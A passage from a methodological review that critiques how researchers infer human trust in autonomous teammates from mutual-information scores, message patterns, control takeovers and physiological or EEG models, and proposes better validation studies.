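A more basic problem is that the IhCTA score compares the pair with a team state that includes the pair. That state is the sum of all the teammates' codes, and two of those codes belong to the pair. In the 60-second example, by contrast, the pair's contact and the team's preparations were separate observations.

In a hypothetical team of three people who ignore one another, each person is active half the time, at random, and is coded 1 when active and 0 when not. The team's total ranges from 0 to 3 and has an entropy of 1.81 bits. Once a researcher knows the total for two of them, the remaining uncertainty is whether the third is active, which is worth 1 bit. The mutual information between the pair's total and the team's total is therefore 1.81 minus 1, or 0.81 bits. This is nearly three times the higher value in the earlier example, even though no one in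 this team influences anyone else.

It gets worse if the codes are unique, like the invented ones in the first table. A team total of 9 tells the researcher exactly what the camera operator and navigator are doing, because no other combination adds up to 9. Knowing the team's state S then removes all uncertainty about the pair's state P:

I(P;S) = H(P) − H(P|S) = H(P) − 0 = H(P).

The score equals the entropy of the pair's own activity, so it does not depend on what the third teammate did. A pair that is active half the time would score 1 bit, and one that is active a tenth of the time would score 0.47 bits. Replacing the pilot's record with that of a pilot from another mission would not change the camera operator and navigator's score.

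In that case, "influence fell" would only mean that the pair's activity became less varied. The score might have fallen in the first team because the navigator sent the camera operator fewer messages, and risen in the other pair because the navigator sent the pilot more. More activity can also lower the score. A pair that goes from being active half the time to nine-tenths of the time drops from 1 bit to 0.47, and so does a pair that goes from half the time to one-tenth.

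This may well apply to the published score, because Grimm and colleagues deliberately used codes with unique sums on the same testbed, and the IhCTA paper also describes mutually exclusive states that the researchers add together. But the paper does not give enough of the coding to be sure. The researchers might have used different codes for the pair and for the team, or sorted the totals into bins before calculating. Binning would break the exact identity, but it would also group totals such as 8 and 9 merely because their labels are close.

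The researchers could fix this problem fairly simply by calculating the mutual information between the pair's state and the third teammate's state. For the three people who ignore one another, that figure is zero, as it should be. To get closer to influence in the ordinary sense, they could test whether the pair's activity now improves a prediction of what the third teammate does ten seconds later, beyond what that teammate's own recent activity predicts.

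### Other reasons for the score to move

Suppose the researchers made that correction. The score could still move for reasons that have nothing to do with distrust.

Workload can change team activity even when trust stays the same. Grimm and colleagues found in two experiments that the entropy of the whole system was higher during failures than in routine flight. One failure blanked much of the camera operator's screen for five minutes, so she had to ask her teammates for the distance to the target and other information. Her exchanges with them would change considerably, but a fault in her own screen gives her no reason to trust the navigator less.

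Learning may also explain part of the drop. The first IhCTA team flew the mission with distrust after the mission without it, so the camera operator had more practice by then and may have needed less from the navigator. A comparison team that flew the same two missions without distrust would show how much of the drop came from practice, but the case study doesn't include one.

Silence is also ambiguous. The camera operator may stop writing to the navigator because she has given up on it, or because its altitude limits have been right thirty times in a row and she has nothing to ask. Distrust can also increase contact, if she starts to confirm every figure. The prediction that distrust reduces influence is therefore less obvious than it looks, because it assumes that people withdraw from a teammate they distrust, when many will check its work instead.

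In the second team, the distrust came from the navigator, and the score that fell was the navigator's score with the camera operator. If the navigator was following the experimenters' script, those instructions alone could have lowered the score.

Even a drop caused by distrust would be hard to interpret, because the score gives one value for a pair that contains two attitudes, hers toward the navigator and the navigator's toward her. (When software or a hidden experimenter plays the navigator, only hers matters, so the score is easier to interpret.) The score also doesn't have separate values for trust and distrust, although the researchers call it a trust/distrust metric. If a rise means trust and a fall means distrust, they have put the two on one scale without arguing for it. The case study contains no example of spreading trust, so we don't know whether the score would rise if trust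 spread.

Other researchers interpret mutual information differently. *Are Neurodynamic Organizations A Fundamental Property of Teamwork?* uses the mutual information between people's brain signals as a measure of team synchrony. *Mutual information-based teamwork evaluation in real-world environments*, a study of professional surgeons, uses it as an index of teamwork. The *bio behavioral team dynamics measurement system* calculates entropy and mutual information in real time to track how a team adapts and who has influence in it. These uses may all be sensible, but mutual information can't be measuring trust in all of them. It measures dependence between two sequences, and researchers have to use the experiment to determine what that dependence means.

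### Entropy and trust ratings in 21 teams

*Exploring Dynamic Influences on Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a later study on the same testbed, did compare team activity with questionnaires. It used entropy rather than the IhCTA score, so it doesn't validate that score directly, but it does test the broader idea that the variety in a team's activity carries information about trust.

The researchers recruited 42 people and formed 21 teams, each with two participants and a pilot. The pilot was working software in some teams and a trained experimenter in others. After training and a practice mission, each team flew four missions of about 40 minutes. Participants filled in two trust questionnaires, the Jian scale and a 25-item one, before training, after mission 3 and after mission 4. The analysis used only the first two sets of responses, because every team had a human pilot in mission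 4.

For missions 1 to 3, the researchers calculated entropy in ten layers. Four concerned the aircraft: alarms, turns, changes of altitude or airspeed, and switches of resources. Each of the three roles had two more layers, one for events related to the role and one for its controls. After removing one team whose data had an unusually strong effect on the results, the researchers used the ten entropies and the type of pilot to predict trust.

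The first regression accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in trust (R² = 0.911, p = 0.004). More varied turning and resource switching went with higher trust, and more varied alarms and pilot controls went with lower trust. Teams with the software pilot also had lower trust.

But this model has 11 predictors for 20 teams. Even 11 columns of random numbers would give an expected R² of 11/19, or 0.58. Adjusting for the number of predictors lowers the published R² to 0.789, which is still high, so the more serious problem is collinearity. The predictors largely duplicated one another, as one would expect when the pilot's controls make the aircraft turn. This overlap is usually measured by the variance inflation factor, and the researchers treated anything above 5 as a warning. The factor was 11.5 for the type of pilot and 13.5 for the pilot's controls. The latter means that the other predictors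 account for about 93 per cent of the variation in the pilot's controls, and that the coefficient for the controls is 3.7 times as uncertain as it would be without the overlap. With this much overlap, adding or removing one team can change a coefficient's size or even its sign.

The researchers recognised this and combined the predictors into three components, which kept 78 per cent of the variation in the predictors. R² then fell to 0.25, and the model was no longer significant (p = 0.191). One of the three components was significant on its own (p = 0.047). It consisted mainly of resource switching, turning and the type of pilot, with a smaller contribution from alarms. If none of the three components were related to trust, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of at least one having a p-value below 0.05.

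They interpret this component as repeating the first model's pattern, which it does for turning and resource switching. But alarms and the software pilot had negative coefficients in the first model and have positive weights in this component, which is associated with higher trust. Unless the coding of the pilot variable changed between the two analyses, two of the four variables have reversed direction. Collinearity produces this kind of instability.

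They draw cautious conclusions, describing potential predictors and partial evidence, noting the modest sample, and recommending that trust be measured more often. More frequent measurement matters most for a real-time score, because with about two hours of flying between the questionnaires, the data can't show whether entropy and trust move together during a mission. At best, the data show that teams with more of one kind of activity ended up with different ratings.

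Several of the IhCTA researchers have since used interviews instead. *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI teammate. An Air Force grant for research on *The Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-Autonomy Teaming Constellations* ended in September 2024. The group does not appear to have published a test of the IhCTA score against ratings.

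### A study that could validate the score

A researcher could check whether a pair's score measures the pair's influence on the rest of the team without recruiting new participants. In the recorded missions, the researcher would replace the third teammate's record with that of the same role in another team, then recalculate each pair's score. If the scores hardly change, they do not measure that influence, and there would be little point in testing them against trust until someone corrects the formula.

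If the score passes, the next step is an experiment that changes trust, distrust and workload separately. The proposed test of whether trust and distrust are separate already includes two events for this, the "no data" replies and the news of an intruder. Extra alarms would be a third event, one that changes only workload. The order of events should vary between teams, and some missions should have no unusual events.

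| Event | Expected trust in the navigator | Expected distrust | Expected workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| The navigator answers some requests with "no data" | Falls | Changes little | Rises somewhat |
| She learns that an intruder had access to the navigator | Changes little | Rises | Changes little |
| Extra alarms go off at her own station | Changes little | Changes little | Rises |

The navigator should send the same number of messages at the same times in every mission, so that the script itself doesn't change the score. This is possible because "no data" also counts as a message. Comparing scores on a later target, where the navigator behaves normally again, would be even safer.

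She would rate her trust and distrust in separate questions shortly before and after each event, and at some uneventful moments. Her ratings would show whether the expected changes in the table occurred. Because answering questions changes what people do, some teams should fly without ratings. If their scores change differently after the same events, the questions have interfered with the activity the score is supposed to measure.

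Researchers should fix the codes, the window, the pair and the predicted direction on one set of teams, and then predict the ratings of teams they haven't used. They have to split the data by team, not by second, because two seconds from the same flight are so alike that a model could appear to predict trust when it has only recognised the team. To justify using mutual information, the score should also predict the ratings better than simpler measures such as the number of messages between the two teammates, the entropy of their activity, and the time since the mission began.

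Such a study would have to be larger than those so far. With one score and one rating per team, researchers would need about 29 teams for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the two, and about 85 teams for a correlation of 0.3. The first of Grimm and colleagues' experiments had 22. Repeated ratings within each team would help somewhat, but 20 ratings from one camera operator provide much less information than one rating from each of 20 operators.

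A score that fell after "no data" and after the news of the intruder, but not after the extra alarms, could plausibly measure a general attitude to the navigator. Measuring both trust and distrust would require two values, one that follows the camera operator's trust ratings when the navigator is unhelpful and another that follows her distrust ratings when it may be compromised. The scores of different pairs of teammates might conceivably provide these values, for instance if distrust of the navigator led the camera operator to ask the pilot for confirmation, while low trust only made her slower to use the navigator's figures.

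## What do messages and control actions reveal about trust?

Researchers can skip the task analysis and look for trust in simpler records of what a team does. They can count the messages people send before anyone asks, calculate how regularly a team's pattern of messages repeats, or time how long a person keeps control after taking over from the machine. The simulator's log already contains these data, so the measures take little extra work. But without an analysis of why trust should affect an action, researchers can easily mistake the effects of something else, such as a person's workload or instructions, for trust.

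### How regular the messages are

In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) studied 22 teams on the RPAS testbed. The teams flew ten missions in two sessions, with a hidden experimenter as the pilot. The 2019 trust study by McNeese's group had the same design, so the two papers probably analyse the same flights. From mission 2 onwards, each mission had one automation failure, in which a display stopped working, and one autonomy failure, in which the pilot gave wrong information or did the wrong thing.

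The researchers ran a factor analysis on the 25-item trust questionnaire, which participants answered once in each session, and kept two factors, trust in the pilot and willingness to be vulnerable to teammates. Trust in the pilot fell between the sessions (p = 0.033), while willingness to be vulnerable hardly changed.

To describe the team's interaction, the researchers recorded whether each teammate sent at least one message in each minute (1) or none (0). They then used recurrence analysis, which compares every minute with every later minute and marks the pairs that match. They illustrate it with a sequence of 11 steps, which could be the camera operator's first 11 minutes:

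| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 55 pairs of minutes. She wrote in both minutes of 6 pairs and in neither minute of 21, so 27 pairs match. The recurrence rate is 27/55, or 49 per cent.

Some matches occur in runs. The values in minutes 4 to 7 (1, 0, 0, 0) repeat in minutes 8 to 11, which gives four matches in a row. Determinism is the share of matches that belong to runs. If a run needs at least two matches, 18 of the 27 matches count, or 67 per cent. The third measure is the length of the longest run, here 4. Demir and colleagues interpret the recurrence rate as the strength of the team's coupling, determinism as its predictability, and the length of the longest run as its stability.

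For a whole team, two minutes match only if each of the three teammates did the same thing in both. If the navigator and pilot sent messages in minute 4 and the camera operator didn't, a later minute matches only if the same two sent messages and the camera operator again didn't.

The three measures together accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in trust in the pilot. Trust was higher in teams with a higher recurrence rate and lower in teams with very stable patterns. It had a U-shaped relationship with determinism and was lowest when determinism was about 19 per cent. The two example teams had determinism of 51 and 56 per cent in mission 10, so it is unclear how many teams were in the range below 19 per cent, where trust fell as determinism rose.

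The evidence for these relationships is weaker than the p-values suggest. The regression treats 84 sets of answers as independent, but teammates share the same interaction measures, so 22 teams in two sessions provide at most 44 different values for each measure. If the same 16 per cent came from 44 independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.14. This is only a rough check, because averaging the two teammates' trust might strengthen the relationship. The researchers also chose the predictors by stepwise selection, which makes p-values too small.

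The recurrence rate also depends on how often people write, even if they don't coordinate. If three people each write in 32 of 40 minutes, at unrelated times, the expected rate is about 30 per cent. If each writes in one more minute, it rises to about 35 per cent. Demir and colleagues' two example teams had rates of 31 and 36 per cent, and the researchers attribute the higher rate to more interaction. More interaction could explain the difference, but a team whose members each wrote in only 7 of 40 minutes would also be expected to score about 35 per cent, because shared silence counts as a match. Researchers could control for this by shuffling the order of each person's minutes and checking whether the real rate exceeds the shuffled one.

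Demir and colleagues conclude that such measures can be considered objective measures of trust. However, none of the three changed between the sessions, so anyone monitoring the teams with them would have missed the main change in trust that the questionnaire found, which was a fall in trust in the pilot. The researchers also averaged each measure over a whole session, so their analysis doesn't test whether it follows trust during a mission.

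The results on recovery may be more useful. Teams with a higher recurrence rate trusted the pilot more but recovered from fewer of its failures, and recovery was best at moderate levels of trust. So a high recurrence rate is no reason to think a team is relying on its pilot wisely.

### Trust and team performance

Messages and trust may both depend on how well a team is doing. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared low-, medium- and high-performing teams in the RPAS simulation. The low-performing teams trusted the autonomous pilot less than the others did, but trust in it fell over time in all three groups.

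We can't tell from this whether low trust harmed performance or poor performance lowered trust. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, participants saw their scores after every mission beside the average for earlier teams, and a pair who kept seeing bad scores might well have blamed the pilot. They might have blamed each other too, which would fit McNeese and colleagues' finding that low- and medium-performing teams also reported less trust in their human teammates.

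### Information sent before anyone asks

Anticipatory pushing means sending a teammate information that one expects them to need, without waiting for a request. For example, the navigator might tell the pilot the next waypoint and its altitude limits. In the master's thesis *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, Bhatti (2021) tested whether people trust a teammate more when that teammate pushes more information to them.

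Bhatti used recorded chat from 28 teams on the RPAS testbed, where a hidden experimenter again played the pilot. The first mission was routine, and the next four had failures. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first and last missions. Two people coded a tenth of the messages and agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.87), so one of them coded the rest.

The simple correlations did not support a link between pushing and trust. In the missions with failures, the navigator's pushing and the camera operator's trust in the navigator correlated at 0.06, though with only 28 teams the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. A regression that combined pairs of teammates and sessions found a positive relationship for this pair in these missions and a marginally negative one in the routine mission. The regression accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in trust.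 Bhatti concludes that pushing is positively associated with trust between people, but this conclusion depends on a complicated model, and the simple correlation does not support it.

Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, used the same data to compare human pairs with pairs of a human and the supposed AI. According to their abstract, when conditions got worse, pushing and trust both rose between humans and both fell between humans and the AI. Their results section and the averages in the thesis conflict with the abstract on pushing. The table combines the thesis's three training groups and shows trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

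| Sender and recipient | Pushes per mission, routine | Pushes per mission, failures | Sender's trust in recipient, routine | Sender's trust in recipient, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator to camera operator | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.26 | 3.54 |
| Camera operator to navigator | 0 | 0.4 | 3.54 | 3.58 |
| Navigator to pilot | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.18 | 3.04 |
| Camera operator to pilot | 0 | 0.2 | 3.30 | 2.93 |

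When things went wrong, people pushed more information to everyone, but their trust in each other rose while their trust in the pilot fell. A researcher who saw only the messages could not have told whether trust had risen or fallen. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that people were exerting more control over the pilot because it was behaving abnormally. The missions with failures also came later, so practice may explain some of the increase in messages.

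Training also affected how often people pushed information. One group had learned what information each teammate held and how to pass it on in time. In the missions with failures, navigators in this group pushed information to the pilot an average of 4.6 times per mission, compared with 2.2 in the control group. Navigators in the two groups trusted the pilot about equally (2.95 and 2.82). The groups had only nine and ten teams, and pushing varied widely within them, but more pushing with similar trust would fit the explanation that people pushed information because they had been trained to.

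Even if pushing information did reflect trust, it was too rare to track trust in real time, since the camera operator sent the navigator fewer than one such message every two missions. The pilot's script didn't allow it to push information, so the study can't show whether people trust a machine more when it does.

Researchers can also look at word matching, the extent to which teammates use the same words. In the RPAS testbed, though, participants had a sheet of example phrases for writing to the pilot, so two people might use the same words because both were reading the sheet. The messages could also reflect attitudes other than trust. Cohen, Demir and colleagues investigated whether communication on this testbed could measure how human-like people find their autonomous teammate.

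### Taking over the controls

Taking over from a machine looks like a more direct sign of distrust. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people played a game in which they defended cities against falling missiles. A software agent aimed the gun and the player fired it, but the player could take over the aiming at any moment. After each 90-second round, players rated their trust in the agent from 1 (complete distrust) to 11 (total trust).

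The researchers varied how accurate the agents were and whether their errors were predictable. A predictable agent always missed in the same direction, for example above and to the right.

| Agent | Seconds the player did the aiming | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| More accurate, predictable errors | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| More accurate, unpredictable errors | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Less accurate, predictable errors | 24.2 | 2.2 |
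| Less accurate, unpredictable errors | 27.7 | 2.2 |
| None | 25.1 | – |

The time players spent in control correlated with trust at −0.80, the strongest relationship between an action and trust among these studies. Workload (−0.73) and every measure of performance correlated with trust less strongly. Players trusted an accurate agent more, and took over from it less, when its errors were predictable.

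But the correlation combines agents that ranged from perfect to nearly useless. A bad agent makes players take over and also gives them a reason to trust it less, so takeovers and low trust would be correlated even if trust had no effect on players' decisions to take over. A better test would compare people playing with the same agent at the same difficulty, to see whether those who trusted it less took over more. Daronnat and colleagues don't report that comparison.

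They also report that a model using time in control, performance, difficulty, workload, age and gender predicted trust with an adjusted R² of 0.915. This figure is doubtful because other values in the same table are inconsistent. Gender alone has an R² of 0.626, although its correlation with trust was −0.018. Time in control alone has an R² of only 0.082, but its correlation of −0.80 implies about 0.64. Regressions without an intercept could produce this pattern, because R² then measures how much better the prediction is than guessing zero, and almost any variable that is always positive would look useful.

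With the less accurate agents, players aimed for about as long as they did with no agent. This was sensible regardless of how they felt about the agents, because players destroyed 64 per cent of the missiles alone, whereas the less accurate agents would have hit about 30 per cent by themselves. A player who is already doing all the aiming can't take over any more, so the measure can't distinguish a player who thinks the agent is useless from one who thinks it is dangerous.

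### Moving together

Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, used movement as well as messages to study trust. Their 22 participants, including a police officer and a firefighter, each searched a room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots driven by hidden experimenters. Participants scanned some codes alone and had to call a robot to help with others. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding between minutes 3 and 6.

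Those participants reported less trust afterwards than the others did. They also sent the robots about 35 messages, compared with about 12 in the other group. Their searches took longer, but they still sent about twice as many messages per minute. The interviews suggest that some people kept pressing the call button because nobody came. If we took messages as a sign of willingness to work with a robot, the higher count would look like rising trust.

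Distance is just as easy to misread. Participants in both groups stayed closer to the blue robot and completed more joint tasks with it, but not necessarily because they trusted it more. The demonstration before the search had led most of them to set off anticlockwise, the same way the blue robot went, and several said they called whichever robot was nearest.

Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, analysed what appears to be the same experiment for movement synchrony, which is how far a person's and a robot's movements vary together over time. When the person and robot were close enough to each other, greater synchrony correlated with changes in reported trust. The researchers hope that such measures could give early warning that trust needs repair. But a robot that ignores calls will probably move less in step with the person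 and also give the person a reason to trust it less, so the robot's behaviour alone could explain the correlation.

An experiment that directly controls synchrony avoids this problem. *In Sync* (Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) used a simple robot that bends to follow a person's movements. Synchronised movement raised scores on a trust questionnaire but did not affect how willing people were to spend money in a trust game. So synchrony may cause people to report more trust, but the experiment does not show that trust causes synchrony. The result also suggests that reported trust can change without a change in behaviour.

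### Separating the causes of one action

A player in the missile game may take the crosshair from the agent for several reasons. She may expect the agent to miss, have only one missile on the screen and nothing better to do, or want to see how the agent reacts. She may also be following instructions, since Daronnat and colleagues told players that they could always correct the aim. If she leaves the agent alone during a difficult round, she may be too busy to intervene.

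A researcher can separate workload from distrust by varying the agent's accuracy and the number of missiles independently. If players take over more when there are fewer missiles, whatever the agent's accuracy, it is probably because they have time to spare. The order of difficulty has to vary too. Daronnat and colleagues always ordered the rounds from easy to hard, so a change between rounds could come from difficulty or from experience with the agent.

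A researcher can easily test the effect of instructions by giving them to a randomly chosen half of the players, much as training differed between teams in Bhatti's data. To test for curiosity, the researcher could let players try out the agent before the game, then deduct a few points for each takeover during it. Takeovers that disappear under these conditions were probably exploratory. But the penalty could also discourage players who have mild doubts, so it should be the same for every agent.

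To isolate the player's attitude, an experiment should vary only her history with the agent and keep the current situation the same. One group would first play with an agent that makes serious errors, and another with one that makes none. Both groups would then face the same missiles with an agent that aims in the same way. If the first group takes over more, the agent's current aim can't explain it. Both groups should also do equally well in the first part, perhaps because the errors are corrected before they lower the score, so that the groups don't differ in confidence or frustration.

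Researchers can also ask people why they did or didn't act, after a random sample of takeovers and at some moments when they did nothing. Milivojevic and colleagues' interviews suggest this is worth the interruption, because participants interpreted an unresponsive robot in different ways. Some thought it was selfish, while others thought it had a signal problem or was doing something more important. Their responses also varied, with some waiting, some calling again and some carrying on alone.

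None of these measures has been shown to distinguish distrust from low trust. Daronnat and colleagues' rating puts distrust and trust at opposite ends of one scale, and the other studies compare actions with scores for trust alone. One of Milivojevic and colleagues' participants described something like the difference. The participant first attributed the robot's silence to a communications error, but began to question its integrity after it had happened three or four times. A log of button presses would show only repeated calls, not this change in how the participant explained the silence.

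To distinguish a lack of trust from distrust using behaviour, researchers would need to offer separate actions for doing without the machine's help and for guarding against it. In the missile game, taking the crosshair does both. The game could also let players buy a shield that protects a city from the agent's stray shots but destroys no missiles. A player who thinks the agent is merely useless would aim for herself and have no reason to buy the shield, while one who expects the agent to do damage would buy it even when she is too busy to aim.

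## Can bodily signals track trust?

Between targets, the camera operator may have nothing to click and nobody to write to, so the log contains no evidence about her trust, but her heart, eyes and brain still produce signals. Researchers have built models that estimate trust from such signals every 30 or 45 seconds, and some of the estimates match people's ratings fairly well. But most of the tests use people whose earlier ratings helped train the model. These tests don't show how much of the match reflects changes in trust rather than differences between people or in how busy they are.

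### How researchers build a trust model

A researcher records signals while someone works and asks for a trust rating now and then. She cuts the recording into stretches that each end at a rating, and turns every stretch into numbers called features, such as average heart rate, number of blinks, or how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. Then she fits an equation that predicts the ratings from the features:

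predicted trust = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Once fitted, the equation can estimate a trust rating for periods when nobody asked for one. Researchers check the equation by using it to predict ratings they left out of the fitting.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious of these models. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that examined satellite data for troop movements. They could open the images behind a classification and agree or disagree with it, and they also chose places for the satellites to scan. Each person worked with a different system on each of four days. The systems were right either 67 or 84 per cent of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. The task paused every 45 seconds for participants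 to mark how far they agreed with "I trust this autonomous system", which produced 2,304 ratings.

Participants wore six kinds of sensor, which recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and, in two ways, brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to estimate the oxygen in blood near the brain's surface.

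The researchers calculated about 680 features. The non-bodily ones included clicks, age, race, attitudes to automation, the session number, and a rating after each trial of how much the person had relied on the system. The heart, breathing, skin and eye features came in eight versions, each adjusted differently for the person's normal level, which brings the total to nearly 1,800 candidate features.

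To choose among them, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. They ran it many times, because the result depends partly on how the data are divided, and then fitted an ordinary regression to the features that remained. The final models had 320 predictors on average, or one for every six ratings used in the fitting. To test the models, they held back one of the six trials from every session. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random choices of held-back trials, and the average Q² was 0.64.

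### What a Q² of 0.64 means

Q² compares a model's errors on held-back data with the errors of someone who always guesses the average:

Q² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − average)².

Q² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. Rindfuss and colleagues' models had a typical error (root-mean-square error) of 0.126 on a trust scale from 0 to 1. Their Q² implies that guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.21.

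The overall average is an easy baseline to beat because it is the same for everybody. Suppose one camera operator's held-back ratings are 70 and 90, and another's are 20 and 40. The overall average is 55. A model that always predicts 80 for the first operator and 30 for the second has a Q² of 0.86, even though its predictions contain no information about when either operator's trust changed.

Rindfuss and colleagues' models could learn such averages. The version fitted to all the data kept 14 background features, more than enough to tell 12 people apart. Each system also had its own day, and the training data included five other trials from the same day as the held-back trial. The researchers don't report the obvious comparison, which is with the person's average rating in those five trials. They do show that predictions and ratings generally moved in the same direction within held-back trials,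 so the models probably picked up some real changes in trust. But the models were less accurate for the people whose trust swung most, for whom a real-time measure would be most useful. In one set of tests, the errors for two such people were 0.15 and 0.21, compared with 0.07 for the most accurately predicted person.

Predicting a new person's trust is harder because people differ in resting heart rate, reaction to effort and use of a rating scale. When the researchers held back all of a person's data, their predictions for that person got worse, but they don't say by how much.

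Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues reported both tests in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*. Fifteen participants docked a simulated spacecraft with advice from an autonomous system. The models used actions and other information rather than bodily signals, but the two tests differ in the same way.

| Information in the trust model | Q² on unseen trials | Q² on unseen people |
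|---|---|---|
| Time taken to act on the advice | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| The same, plus events in the task | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus the person's background | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Background information also improved predictions for people outside the training data, so it does more than identify individuals already in that data. Researchers can use it to estimate who tends to trust machines, but not to detect when that trust changes.

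The best result for bodily signals on unseen people comes from Richardson, Kintz and colleagues (2025), in *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*. They recorded heart, breathing, skin and eye signals from ten people who monitored a simulated space habitat, and predicted each person's trust from the other nine people's data with a Q² of 0.58. They describe the test as internal cross-validation, and Rindfuss and colleagues use "internal validation" to mean choosing features with the whole dataset, including the part later used for testing. If that happened here, the held-out person's data influenced the choice of features, and 0.58 is probably too high. Participants also rated their trust only once per trial, after 50 to 95 seconds of work, so the result doesn't show whether the model can follow trust within a trial.

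### Predicting trust from the brain alone

*An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether connections between brain regions predict trust better than the strength of activity in each region. Ten students watched a simulated robot arm place coloured cubes on a space station rack with either 90 or 30 per cent accuracy. They moved a trust slider whenever they wanted, between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

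The baseline model used signal power, the strength of the EEG at different frequencies. For the alternative, the researchers treated two electrodes as connected if the timing difference between their waves stayed stable over 0.4 seconds. They summarised this network with five measures, such as density (the share of possible connections that are present). Both approaches gave 170 features, and the researchers selected 30 for each person's model.

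With a network of electrodes over the front and centre of the head, the error was lower than with signal power in all ten people, but the median reduction was only about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. One person's error fell by 0.52, mainly because the power model did so badly, since always guessing 0.5 would never give an error above 0.5. The researchers publish differences between errors rather than the errors themselves, but their percentages imply errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 with signal power for four other people. No network reduced these by more than 0.02.

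The test was also easy because Bales and colleagues drew test points at random from the same session as the training points. Some participants moved the slider back and forth before settling on a value, so a test point could come seconds after a training point. Moving the slider also requires a hand movement that depends on the rating. EEG recorded at that moment may reflect the movement, especially over the centre of the head, where the brain controls motor activity. Rindfuss and colleagues left slider movements out of their signals for this reason.

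*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) used the satellite task again, with ten people and 62 electrodes. Participants rated their trust every 30 seconds. The researchers built a separate model for each person from 372 features, the EEG power in six frequency bands at each electrode.

A state-space model assumes a hidden state that carries over from one moment to the next:

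xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + noise.

The hidden state x is a pair of numbers, and A describes how they tend to change. A small neural network reduces the 372 features to two numbers, a noisy reading of the hidden state. The model combines this reading with its earlier estimate of the state, and another network converts the result into a trust value. One odd burst of brain activity therefore affects the trust estimate less than it would if the model treated each 30-second window separately.

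The researchers compared this model with a linear state-space model and with a static model that ignores time.

| Model | Correlation with ratings | Error (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.364 | 0.170 |
| Linear state-space | 0.489 | 0.128 |
| Non-linear state-space | 0.600 | 0.123 |

The non-linear model's correlation was significantly higher than the linear model's (p = 0.002), but its error was not significantly lower (p = 0.297). Most of the reduction in error came from accounting for time, which the linear model also does.

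These tests used new trials from people and days already in the training data. Participants used each system on only one day, so anything that made the EEG different that day, such as the position of the cap or a bad night's sleep, could help a model identify the system. The model could then predict roughly how much they trusted that system without detecting trust. Testing on a whole day left out of training would show how much this matters.

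The features that mattered most in Qin and colleagues' models included slow activity (1 to 4 Hz) at the front of the head. Blinks and eye movements also produce slow signals there. Qin and colleagues used a standard method to remove such artefacts, but Bales and colleagues considered the problem serious enough to discard all activity below 9.5 Hz. The EEG model may therefore rely partly on signals from the eyes.

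### Where people look

An eye tracker is easier to use than an EEG cap, because it can sit below the screen. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) analysed eye movements from the tornado rescue simulation, in which people pressed keys to rate their trust while directing drones. They excluded six people whose ratings varied too little, leaving 22.

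For each rating, the researchers mapped where the person had looked during the previous 30 seconds. They labelled the rating "low" or "high" relative to that person's median, and trained a separate model for each person. When trust was low, people's gaze was more scattered, which would make sense if they were checking the advice. But a recommended path through a no-fly zone could also make someone look around the map, whatever they thought of the system.

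The best model was right 76 per cent of the time, and the researchers conclude that classifying trust from gaze is viable. The other figures don't support this. The model's recall was 1.00, so it found essentially every case of low trust. Its precision was 0.76, so 24 per cent of the cases it called "low" were high. A program that ignored the eye tracker and always answered "low" would get exactly these results if 76 per cent of the ratings were low. The other models found some cases of high trust but made more mistakes overall than always answering "low" would. A model trained across people did not perform well either.

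### Three hundred variables

Because so many signals might track trust, researchers may want to collect them all and see which ones predict it. The US Army's Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit combines ratings, communication and other data, and an Army analysis considered about 300 variables. Combining sources is sensible because one may help explain another. For example, if the camera operator's heart rate rose, a message log could show that the operator was arguing with the pilot at the time.

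If none of 300 variables were related to trust, about 15 would still have a p-value below 0.05 on average. If 20 were related to trust and the study were large enough to detect 80 per cent of them, it would find about 16 real relationships and 14 false ones, and the p-values alone would not show which were real.

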